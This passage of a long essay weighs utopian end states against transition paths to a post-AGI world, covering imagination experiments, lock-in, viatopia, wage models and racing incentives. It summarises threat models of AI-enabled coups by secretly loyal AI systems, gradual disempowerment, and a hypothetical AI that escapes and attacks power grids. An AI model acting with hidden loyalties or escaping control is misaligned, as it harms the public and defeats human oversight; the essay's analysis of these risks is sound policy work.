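This defence applies to judgements about which world would be best to live in, but not to decisions about which one to aim for, because those also depend on the harm done in getting there. Suppose living in future A would be worth 100 units of wellbeing and living in future B 80. A philosopher can work out that A is the better place to live without learning anything about the transition to either. But if conflict and poverty on the way to A cause a loss of 60 units, and the way to B causes a loss of only 10, B is the better choice by 70 to 40.

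Bostrom seems to accept this limit. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, an interviewer doubted that the United States would share the abundance from AI with everyone, since it is already rich and still denies services to poor people. Bostrom replied, "You might be right", and explained that his book starts by assuming everything goes extremely well.

Some people will face his question long before the world is solved. An accountant who loses her job at 50 may wonder what to do all day while she still has a mortgage to pay. An answer that works for someone with unlimited wealth may not help her much.

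### Students who imagined studying

Fredric Jameson hoped that a utopia with no account of how to reach it would make readers concentrate on the possibility of change. Psychologists have run experiments on a similar question, mostly with students imagining their own futures.

In Pham and Taylor's classic 1999 experiment, some college freshmen imagined themselves studying well for five to seven days before a midterm, others imagined getting a good grade, and a third group imagined both. A control group only monitored themselves. The students who imagined studying started earlier, studied longer and got better grades than those who imagined only the grade. They also planned more and felt less anxious, which appears to explain their better grades.

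Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, investigated why pleasant daydreams might do harm. They suspected that people who enjoy an imagined success relax as if it had already happened. To gauge how energised people were, they measured blood pressure or asked them how excited, enthusiastic and active they felt.

| Participants | What they imagined | Result |
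|---|---|---|
| 164 women | Looking wonderful in high-heeled shoes, or doubts about whether they would | Systolic blood pressure fell by 1.7 points after the pleasant fantasy and rose by 0.2 after the doubts |
| 50 students | Winning a $200 essay prize, or things going badly | Felt energy was 2.2 out of 5 after the pleasant fantasy and 2.8 after the unpleasant one |
| 49 students, of whom 40 finished | A perfect week, or simply the coming week | Felt energy was 2.3 after imagining the perfect week and 3.0 in the other group, who also reported a more successful week afterwards |
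| 80 students, half of them thirsty | A top exam grade, or a glass of cold water | Blood pressure fell by 7.1 points when students who weren't thirsty imagined the grade, and by 4.5 when thirsty ones imagined the water; the other two groups showed no significant fall |

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether visions affect what people do. But it was small, and six of the nine students who dropped out had imagined the perfect week. If the fantasies had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the students' weeks about one time in twenty. The last experiment suggests that people lose the most energy when they imagine getting something they badly need. If that also applied to politics, a vision of a generous dividend might relax the people who needed to campaign for it.

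Kappes and Oettingen count an effortless route to success as part of the fantasy. In their students' written responses, 95% of those who simply described the coming week mentioned a problem or a doubt, compared with 44% of those who imagined a perfect week. A timeline in which everyone learns the right lesson from every crisis may therefore affect readers in the same way as leaving the timeline out.

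Later results are less clear. Mentally rehearsing an action generally seems to help people carry it out, but imagining the process may not work better than imagining the result. *Is Failing to Plan Always Planning to Fail?* reports that people gave up on a goal after imagining the process, but not after imagining the result. Ho and Kwong (2019) suggested in a conference poster, *Process Simulation Hinders and Outcome Simulation Facilitates Subsequent Regulatory Behavior*, that this happens because thinking through the steps makes people feel tired. The explanation is plausible, but a poster is weak evidence.

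In *On the Dangers of Overthinking*, Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski (2025) asked Polish psychology students to write about an exam they would take in about three weeks. Of the 61 students they analysed, 29 wrote only about the success they wanted, and 32 also described obstacles. The two groups' grades did not differ significantly. Among the students who described obstacles, those whose minds often wandered to the exam did worse, perhaps because they dwelt on what might go wrong. The researchers didn't assign students to the groups, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the result raises the possibility that readers who learn about every difficulty will worry instead of acting.

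### From an exam to a society

Imagining a better society may work differently from imagining a better grade. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) began with a survey of 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who liked to think about ideal societies were more willing to work for change, but also more drawn to escapist daydreams.

The team then ran an experiment with 201 Americans, most of whom wrote a description of their own utopia. On a seven-point scale, the utopia writers rated their willingness to act for change at 4.8 on average, compared with 4.3 for a control group. This effect is modest, as a randomly chosen utopia writer would be more willing to act than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60% of the time. The utopia writers were also less satisfied with their society, but no keener to escape into fantasy.

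In a further experiment with 197 people, participants became more willing to act if they described their utopia alone or before describing their present society. Those who described the present first and then a utopia were no more willing than people who hadn't thought about utopia at all. This may support the contest organisers' decision to tell entrants to start in 2045.

Fernando and colleagues think anyone who imagines an ideal society automatically compares it with the real one, so even a pure utopia reminds people of what is wrong. That could explain why their results differ from those of Kappes and Oettingen. The two teams also measured different things. Saying you would volunteer or donate money is easy, and the researchers did not check whether anyone did.

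Both teams could be right if visions help recruit people but prepare them poorly for difficult work. Kappes and Oettingen mention earlier findings that imagining a pleasant result can help with easy tasks, such as posting a prepaid card or accepting a free trial of cable television. Joining one of Bellamy's Nationalist Clubs was also fairly easy, but taking over the railways was harder.

The kind of utopia may also matter. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared green utopias with science-fiction ones in follow-up experiments, and people associated the green ones with warmth and other attractive qualities. Most visions of life after AGI are closer to the science-fiction kind.

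None of these results transfers easily to a whole society. A citizen who imagines Congress passing a tax can't carry out that step, as a student who imagines studying can, and may also face lobbyists working against it. The participants in these experiments also imagined their own futures, invented their own utopias or, in one case, followed a few lines of script, whereas most people encounter a positive vision of AI by reading someone else's.

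The findings about process probably apply best to readers who have steps of their own to take. A treasury official who will have to draft the dividend law is in a similar position to the student. She might prepare better by imagining the committee hearing where a senator asks what happens if the companies move abroad. Someone who can do little except vote might benefit more from imagining the result.

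Researchers could test this by giving one group of readers a description of the country with the dividend, and a second group the same description with a smooth history of how it came about. A third group would read a history that included a strike and a lost vote. Six months later, they could check who had joined a campaign or written to a legislator, and whether any of them could say what the legislator should do.

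## Whether the path decides which end states can still be reached

Someone who campaigns for an AI dividend can leave the route to other people if every route keeps the dividend possible. Many writers on AI doubt that every route will. They argue that some decisions in the middle years will be very hard to reverse, and that those decisions differ in which end states they leave open. If both claims are true, nobody can sensibly choose an end state without also considering the paths to it.

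The argument also depends on a third premise, that people can tell beforehand which decisions lead to which end states. If they can't, the path may still determine their future, but thinking about it won't help them choose.

### Getting there and staying there

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if people could bring it about. This raises the separate questions of whether an end state is accessible, meaning that some sequence of actions leads to it from where people are now, and whether it is stable, meaning that it would last once they got there.

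Sweden's share funds were accessible but not stable, since parliament created them and a later government abolished them. Proportional representation would probably be stable in Britain, since other countries have kept it for generations, but it is hard to reach. Guillery points out in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy* that the present voting system tends to give most seats to the big parties, which have no interest in changing it.

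Guillery thinks "feasible" has no single meaning, because what counts as feasible depends on which facts a person holds fixed. Proportional representation is infeasible if the parties and their interests stay as they are, but not if those can change. Feasibility also depends on the starting date, since an end state that can be reached from 2027 may be unreachable from 2035 if somebody has gained the power to block it in the meantime.

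Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish a categorical test of feasibility from a comparative one. Similarly, a decision in the middle years might rule out an end state or only make it less likely. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough to give the campaigner a reason to care about the path.

### An urn with two colours

The economist Brian Arthur used a game to explain how early accidents can decide which of several technologies takes over a market. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

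If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of drawing red next is two-thirds. After a second red, it rises to three-quarters. The probability of four reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or one in five, compared with one in sixteen for four heads in a row from a fair coin. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but at the start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

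One ball affects the outcome far more at the beginning than later. Before the first draw, red has a 50% chance of ending up in the majority, and drawing red first raises it to 75%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the chance only from 50% to 54%.

Small changes to the rules produce very different results. Suppose the player draws three balls, returning each one before drawing the next, and adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often. When two thirds of the balls are red, the chance of adding another red is 74%, so the leading colour tends to pull further ahead, and in the long run its share approaches 100%. Now suppose the player draws one ball and adds one of the other colour. A first red draw leaves one red ball and two white, so the next draw will probably be white and add a red. The urn approaches an even split whatever happened first. People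 who worry about lock-in think the middle years will resemble the majority rule, while people who expect the effects of early choices to fade think those years will resemble the opposite-colour rule.

The order of events can also matter when all of them will happen anyway. William MacAskill works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he would like better algorithms to come sooner, other things being equal. AI would then start to automate AI research while the world had fewer chips, so the resulting acceleration would be slower. Kokotajlo's team recommends nearly the reverse in Plan A, which relies on more chips and holds algorithms back. MacAskill and the team agree that the order matters but disagree about which order is safer, so the third premise is in more doubt here than the first two.

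### Three middle states and two endings

A small model with invented numbers shows when the path matters. Suppose the middle years lead to one of three situations: a verified agreement between the United States and China, a commercial race, or a single national AI project. Each situation then leads to one of two permanent end states, one where power is widely shared and one where a small group rules.

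| Middle state | Chance of reaching it | Chance of shared power if the paths differ | If all paths converge | If early choices mostly wash out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20% | 80% | 47% | 50.3% |
| Race | 50% | 50% | 47% | 47.3% |
| National project | 30% | 20% | 47% | 44.3% |

When the paths differ, the overall chance of shared power is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.47.

If campaigners move ten percentage points of probability from the national project to the agreement, that chance rises by six points. If all paths converge, the same campaign has no effect on the end state.

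The last column assumes a 90% chance that some upheaval, such as a war or a new invention, sends society back to the start before either end state becomes permanent. Society then lands in one of the three middle states again, with the original odds. Under this assumption, an agreement gives a 50.3% chance of shared power (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 47%). The campaign raises the overall chance by only 0.6 points, though that might still justify a lot of work because the end state is permanent. The possibility that an upheaval will erase the effects of earlier choices therefore weakens the case for caring about the path, but it has to be very likely to defeat that case.

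Ignorance can have the same effect as convergence. Suppose one option has an 80% chance of a good outcome and the other has 20%, but a campaigner can't tell which is which because she suspects that an agreement might let two governments entrench themselves. She would estimate a 50% chance for each and have no reason to prefer either, even though one is four times as likely to turn out well. If she becomes 75% confident that the agreement is the better option, shifting ten percentage points of probability to it from the alternative raises her estimated chance of a good outcome by three points.

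### How a decision could become permanent

Few political decisions have lasted for many centuries. Rulers die, they can't determine their successors' values, and their institutions gradually change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could remove these limits.

MacAskill's main example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. A dominant government would train the AGI to have enforcement as its goal, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies in several places. Working copies might drift as they learned, so the government would regularly reload the original to check them. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in much the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

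Rulers might also stop ageing, or design new beings who sincerely support them, in which case they wouldn't need to spy on anyone. If technology made defence much easier than attack, whoever held a territory first could keep it indefinitely.

MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in when serious uncertainty about its long-run form shrinks sharply. This makes lock-in a matter of degree, like the odds in the model. He doesn't define it as a state that nobody can leave, because a ruler might be able to change society but never want to.

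Most of these technologies don't exist yet, but MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before they do. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The rulers would have to keep reducing the risk of collapse per term, even though each term would be twice as long as the last. If the risk stayed at 10% per term, the government would have a 66% chance of surviving the first four terms, or 150 years, but it would certainly fall eventually. If the risk halved each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

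*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a quicker way to take power. A coup today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but loyal AI systems could replace them. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or secretly loyal to whoever trained them, and a small group might have sole access to the most capable ones. Obedient robots would have removed the check on the ministers in *News from Nowhere*, who couldn't rely on their soldiers to carry out a second massacre.

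In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without a coup. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself from the profits of AI companies, much as some governments do from oil, and would have less reason to listen to voters.

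Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them, which is a problem for supporters of an AI dividend. Judging by oil states, this danger seems to depend on whether a country becomes a stable democracy before the revenue arrives. Norway was already one when it found oil, and it has remained one. If the comparison holds, voters would be safer securing their political rights, and a legal claim to the dividend, before the AI revenue became large.

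### Whether most paths lead to the same place

Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the path matters much. In their account, companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't, and the same goes for states. If this competitive pressure is strong enough, most paths lead to human disempowerment, and only a path with an agreement strong enough to restrain the competition would avoid it.

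Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this kind of story feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that in reality people act on their interpretation of what is happening, just as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He expects AI's path to branch and sometimes reverse, and thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before such AI arrives.

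Events in 2026 partly support him. The AI employees' request for a slower pace and the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence both came before any AI had taken control of anything important. But people resist most effectively when they have something to withhold, such as their labour or their taxes, and AI may gradually take that away. A backlash might therefore change the outcome in 2028 but not in 2038.

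The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that values could last forever only if a single power imposed them everywhere, and he doubts that any AI project will get far enough ahead to do that. He adds that even a power that ruled the whole Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That limit matters little to the campaigner, since a dictatorship that lasted 300 years would already outlast most people born under it. Hanson's doubt about a sudden lead is more serious. MacAskill answers that lock-in doesn't require one ruler, because several countries could each entrench their own system if defence became easy enough.

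Rulers have often wanted to lock in their values permanently, and have sometimes succeeded even without AI. MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 members of the Cathar sect in southern France. By 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe. He also cites Mary I, who ordered the English to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years her sister Elizabeth had outlawed it.

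MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison illustrates that a long period of change can end, but not when it will. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century. If so, most of what is undecided now will still be undecided in 2100. A third is still a lot for one century to settle, and it would be enough to support the second premise, but the estimate is one philosopher's judgement and doesn't come from a model.

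### The cost of heading for an ideal

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) against heading straight for the best end state, because a step towards an ideal society can make the present one worse. His objection applies even if the path does affect the end state.

Gaus (2018) later illustrated the argument with an imaginary society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can leave each to markets, bureaucrats or voters, which gives 81 combinations. At present, bureaucrats provide public goods and markets handle the other three areas. One group of reformers gives this arrangement 50 points for justice. Their ideal, which scores 100, keeps a market for private goods and leaves the other three areas to voters.

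The reformers could begin by letting voters decide on public goods. This would bring them closer to their ideal, but the score might fall to 40, because incomes would still come from the market and the rich could dominate the votes. Or they could let bureaucrats set incomes, which might raise the score to 60 but would lead away from their democratic ideal. This dilemma, which Gaus calls "The Choice", becomes almost certain to arise as institutions grow in number and affect one another more. The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* gives Lenin as an example. He and his allies opposed gradual reforms because they expected the reforms to work, and that success might leave workers content with a system that was still unjust.

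In Gaus's example, reformers can reverse either step. The decision is harder if they can't. Suppose that after stepping down to 40 they will either reach the ideal at 100 or stay at 40, while the step up to 60 is permanent. Stepping down is worth it only if the chance of reaching the ideal is more than one in three, and the required chance is higher once the years spent at 40 are counted.

Gaus also doubts that they can know the ideal deserves 100 points. People can judge a society one step from their own fairly well, but a society several steps away combines institutions that nobody has seen working together. He expects them to revise their ideal drastically as they get closer to it. The members of a varied society can together see more of the alternatives, but according to the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), they then disagree about what they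 should look for.

### Popper's repairs and MacAskill's way station

Karl Popper had similar worries, and in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he recommended piecemeal engineering, which meant fighting the most urgent evils one at a time instead of rebuilding society to a plan. After a small change, people can see what it did and correct it. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought a government that planned to rebuild society would need to concentrate power, and would then find it hard to hear complaints.

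MacAskill shares Popper's distrust of utopias, most of which look dystopian to later generations. But he thinks piecemeal engineering won't be enough during the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together. The piecemeal approach offers a government no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safe.

MacAskill's alternative is to aim for viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a direction. The conditions he suggests include material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars. People should also be able to reflect on their values and keep many futures open, under institutions that nobody can easily overturn. He and the philosopher Toby Ord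 earlier proposed a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity would debate what a good life is. MacAskill now treats this as one possible viatopia, and thinks that with superintelligent help it might not take long.

Forethought gives a more exact definition in a footnote to MacAskill's essay. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This bar is surprisingly low, since a society with an even chance of the best future or permanent dictatorship would meet it. If shared power in the model is worth 100 and permanent rule by a small group is worth nothing, the commercial race has an expected value of 50 and would count as a viatopia.

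MacAskill offers a second version for people who don't think value can be measured on a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The race would clearly fail that test, so the second version is also a better target for people who do think value can be measured on a scale.

When the interviewer from 80,000 Hours asked whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea, MacAskill called it "deliberately a framework concept" for organising people's thinking. A commenter named Simon had similarly asked, when the essay appeared on the EA Forum, when pursuing viatopia would require different actions from piecemeal reform.

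One such case might arise if, during mass unemployment, the AI companies offered to fund a generous dividend in return for a permanent guarantee that no government would regulate them more strictly. Someone who looked only at the most urgent problem might accept, but someone who wanted viatopia would refuse or insist that the guarantee expire after ten years. Forethought's earlier series *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open, along with preventing autocracy after AGI and slowing the intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill presents such measures as potential actions that he hasn't examined deeply. In the viatopia essay, he promises later essays on what the way station would look like in practice.

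### Who guards the way station

In the EA Forum discussion of Forethought's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill can fairly reply that some conditions, such as avoiding nuclear war, are useful on the way to almost any good future, as an education is useful to a teenager who hasn't chosen a career. This reply is less convincing for his proposal that society should let better arguments win because, as the researcher Wei Dai objected, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

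Even a perfect description of viatopia would not solve the problem it was meant to solve, because society also has to be able to reach this way station, and the way station has to be stable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked how the companies that build AI and the people it may replace would reach agreement before irreversible changes begin. Someone also has to persuade the leader of a race to stop at the way station, even though the leader has the most to lose by doing so.

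Keeping the future open requires a guard that can prevent every company and government from seizing permanent power, and a guard strong enough to do that could probably seize it too. Lenin's temporary workers' state had the same weakness. If several countries share the job, each can block the others from seizing power, but they may also block the decision to move on.

The pause in Plan A is close to a way station. The United States and China, which can destroy each other's data centres, enforce it. But they have to enforce it for only five years, and then people hand control to AI systems.

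MacAskill supports some preparations that could start much sooner. In the interview, he agreed that the United States and China should work out in advance how to stop quickly if they find alarming evidence about AI. He also wants governments to track how much computing power exists, and suggested that both countries bring chips to Switzerland and destroy them together. An expiry date on each commitment would also help, but only if the other parties are still strong enough to make the strongest one give back what it has gained when the ten years are up.

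## The decisions that an omitted transition hides

A visitor to the invented country of 2050, where every adult lives on a dividend from the AI companies, could easily find out how large the payment is, but not whether it began before wages fell or five years afterwards, or what workers had to do to get it. She also wouldn't learn who died waiting for new medicines while regulators held AI back, or who ran the data centres during an emergency. People had to decide all of this in the middle years, and a writer who starts in 2050 has no reason to mention it.

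### Income support before or after wages fall

A government could be making a mistake if it waits for wages to fall before replacing them. In the economic model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages can rise for years and then collapse before AI can do everything people do.

They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as computing improves, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

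Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the workers whom machines replace crowd into the tasks that are left, and this pushes pay down. Suppose *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the amount of capital per worker. If productivity is 1 and tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas become:

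output = 1 / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²)

wage = (output × (1 − *a*))²

With four units of capital per worker, they give these results:

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages more than double, then lose all of that gain as the automated share rises from 55% to 80%. At 80%, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. Output grows until that point, so a finance minister who watched only national income would miss the fall in wages.

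The table holds capital fixed. When people invest in more machines, labour becomes scarcer relative to machines and wages rise, so the result depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How far automation goes | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows by about 2% a year |
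| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

A government can't tell from rising wages which of these scenarios it is in. After a bout of automation, people would need generous support for several years, whereas full automation would require a permanent replacement for wages. If a legislature in the aggressive scenario began work when wages collapsed and took three years to pass a law, it would finish a year after machines became able to do everything. Korinek sensibly concludes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that economic policy must be able to adapt,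 but adapting in time requires early warning, and wages don't provide it in this model.

The model has no unemployment because pay always adjusts until everybody has work. In a real economy with minimum wages, many people would lose their jobs. The outlook for wages also depends on what else the model includes. If AI speeds up research enough, wages can start growing again after the collapse, but a shortage of land or minerals can make them fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. Still, in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek treats a rise in wages followed by a sudden collapse as the likely course.

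American figures for 2026 show no collapse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, which helps keep unemployment low. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less, a fall small enough that it could easily have nothing to do with AI.

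The clearest signs of trouble are among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect.

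Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that a slowdown in hiring can shrink the youngest group of workers even if employers treat all ages alike. If a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because everybody gets a year older and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds. A general slowdown in hiring that happened to hit exposed occupations hardest could therefore explain part of the 19%.

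Researchers who study unemployment disagree too. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people outside the official count who said they wanted a job. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because workers in those occupations were taking longer to find jobs. But in *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) report that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall slowdown in job finding since mid-2023, so AI is probably not the main cause.

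*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, may explain some of the disagreement. Among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A programmer who takes a job in a shop has lost a lot but doesn't count as unemployed. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found a sharper drop in permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations in France, while firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people overall as other firms.

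If AI is behind even part of this, the first people it has hurt are those an unemployment trigger is likely to miss. Anthropic's economic framework starts at about 5% unemployment, and the American rate fell further below that during 2026. Unemployment insurance also generally requires recent work, which a graduate nobody hired doesn't have. Congress would have to decide whether support is only for people who lose a job or also for those who never get one.

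### A promise that workers can't enforce

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that a state expecting to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its added strength later. Its rival may therefore attack now, even if both would prefer a lasting settlement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

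The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found the same problem in domestic politics. Rulers who fear a revolution can promise to tax the rich, but they can lower the taxes again once the crowds go home. Giving poor people the vote is a more convincing offer, because they can still set taxes after the danger has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why European elites extended the franchise in the nineteenth century.

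An example shows how the problem could arise with AI. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers earn 60, and if they stopped working, output would fall by 60. The owners want to automate, which would raise output to 300. In return for the workers' cooperation, they promise them 30% of the new output each year, or 90. The owners would keep 210 instead of the 40 they get now, so both sides would gain.

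After automation, a strike would cut output by only 5%, or 15. Owners who broke the promise would save 90 and lose at most 15. Workers who foresee this should expect to get about 15, so they do better to block the machines and keep their 60. Both sides then miss a deal that would have made them richer. If workers aren't organised enough to block the machines, they end up with about 15.

The promise fails because the payments come after the workers have lost the power to enforce them. If the cost of a strike falls evenly from 60% of output to 5% over ten years, it falls below the promised 30% after about five and a half years. Before then, the owners would lose more from a strike than from paying. Amodei's suggestion that rich companies might keep paying employees they no longer need is a promise of this kind.

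Workers would be safer if they gained ownership while they could still strike. If they received 30% of the companies' shares at the start, the original owners would have to go through the courts or a legislature to take the shares back, which is harder than stopping a payment. The 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed giving the government would be a small step in this direction. However, workers could still lose their shares by selling them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply, so a rule against selling would probably be necessary.

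Political rights could also protect workers, and they may last much longer than economic leverage. American retirees can't threaten to strike, but Social Security accounts for more than a fifth of the federal budget, and politicians are afraid to cut it. Retirees vote in large numbers, younger people expect to retire one day, and most Americans think that people who paid in have earned their pensions. A dividend might build similar support.

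But retirees live in a country that still depends on other voters' work and taxes, and nobody has seen a democracy that depends on neither. Votes and norms might protect the dividend there too, and then an early transfer of shares would have cost the owners something without being strictly necessary. But if votes and norms failed to protect the dividend, it would be too late to arrange a transfer.

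Korinek and Suh's model suggests that workers might keep some leverage for longer than their wages imply. Production requires every task, so until machines could do all of them, a strike by all workers would stop production, even if wages had collapsed years before. Such a strike would be hard to sustain, because millions of badly paid people could take a striker's place.

### Who waits and who races

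Korinek and Suh also consider a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. In their 20-year scenario, the government doesn't interfere for the first 14 years and then holds automation back. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy gives up little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of the output it could have had.

Workers gain from this delay only if they live on wages. If they could rely on a share of the much larger output, they would do better without the delay. How much delay they should want therefore depends on whether they trust the promise of a dividend. Giving them shares early might make them much less keen to hold AI back.

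People who are ill have the most to lose from waiting. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI could eventually prevent 95% of these deaths, as Amodei thinks possible, a year's delay would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths, or roughly 0.12% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.12 percentage points. Kokotajlo's team would expect a well-used year to reduce the risk by far more than that, but if researchers wasted the year, the delay would cause these deaths without making anyone safer.

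Economists have modelled parts of this choice. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) cites Jones's work on the trade-off between growth and existential risk. Ruan also cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and fall partly on people who didn't choose it.

A company that accepts this argument may still be unable to act on it. Suppose two companies compete for profits of 100. They get 50 each if they go at the same speed, but if one slows down alone, it gets 10 and its rival gets 90. A disaster would cost each of them 100. The probability of a disaster is 10% if both slow down, 18% if only one does and 20% if both race. The table shows one company's profit minus its expected loss from a disaster.

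| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 40 | −8 |
| The company races | 72 | 30 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 30, although both would get 40 if they both slowed down. A company that slows down alone gives up most of its profits and reduces the risk by only two points. A fine of 40 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both columns. A government can impose such a fine on companies in its own country, but nobody can impose it on both the United States and China, so Plan A relies on inspectors and the threat to destroy data centres.

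### Handing emergency powers back

If an AI system escaped and attacked power grids, a government would probably seize data centres, restrict the internet and rule by decree for a while. Somebody would later have to end these emergency measures. A vision set in 2050 that only shows an elected parliament in charge leaves out whether the measures were ever imposed and, if they were, who ended them.

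Britain gave up its emergency powers in stages after the Second World War. In May 1940 Parliament let the government direct every person and all property in the country. It also postponed the election due that year, one year at a time. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Winston Churchill proposed continuing his coalition with the Labour Party until Japan's defeat. Labour refused, and Churchill called an election for July. He lost and resigned on the day of the results, while British troops were still fighting in Asia. Some controls lasted much longer, including identity cards until 1952 and food rationing until 1954.

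Germany failed to end a temporary grant of power. In March 1933 its parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own until 1 April 1937. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote. Hitler also needed the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, whose leader asked him to put his guarantees in writing. The party voted for the act before receiving the written guarantees, which never came. By mid-July the government had banned every party except the Nazis. When the act was about to expire, a parliament of Hitler's supporters renewed it.

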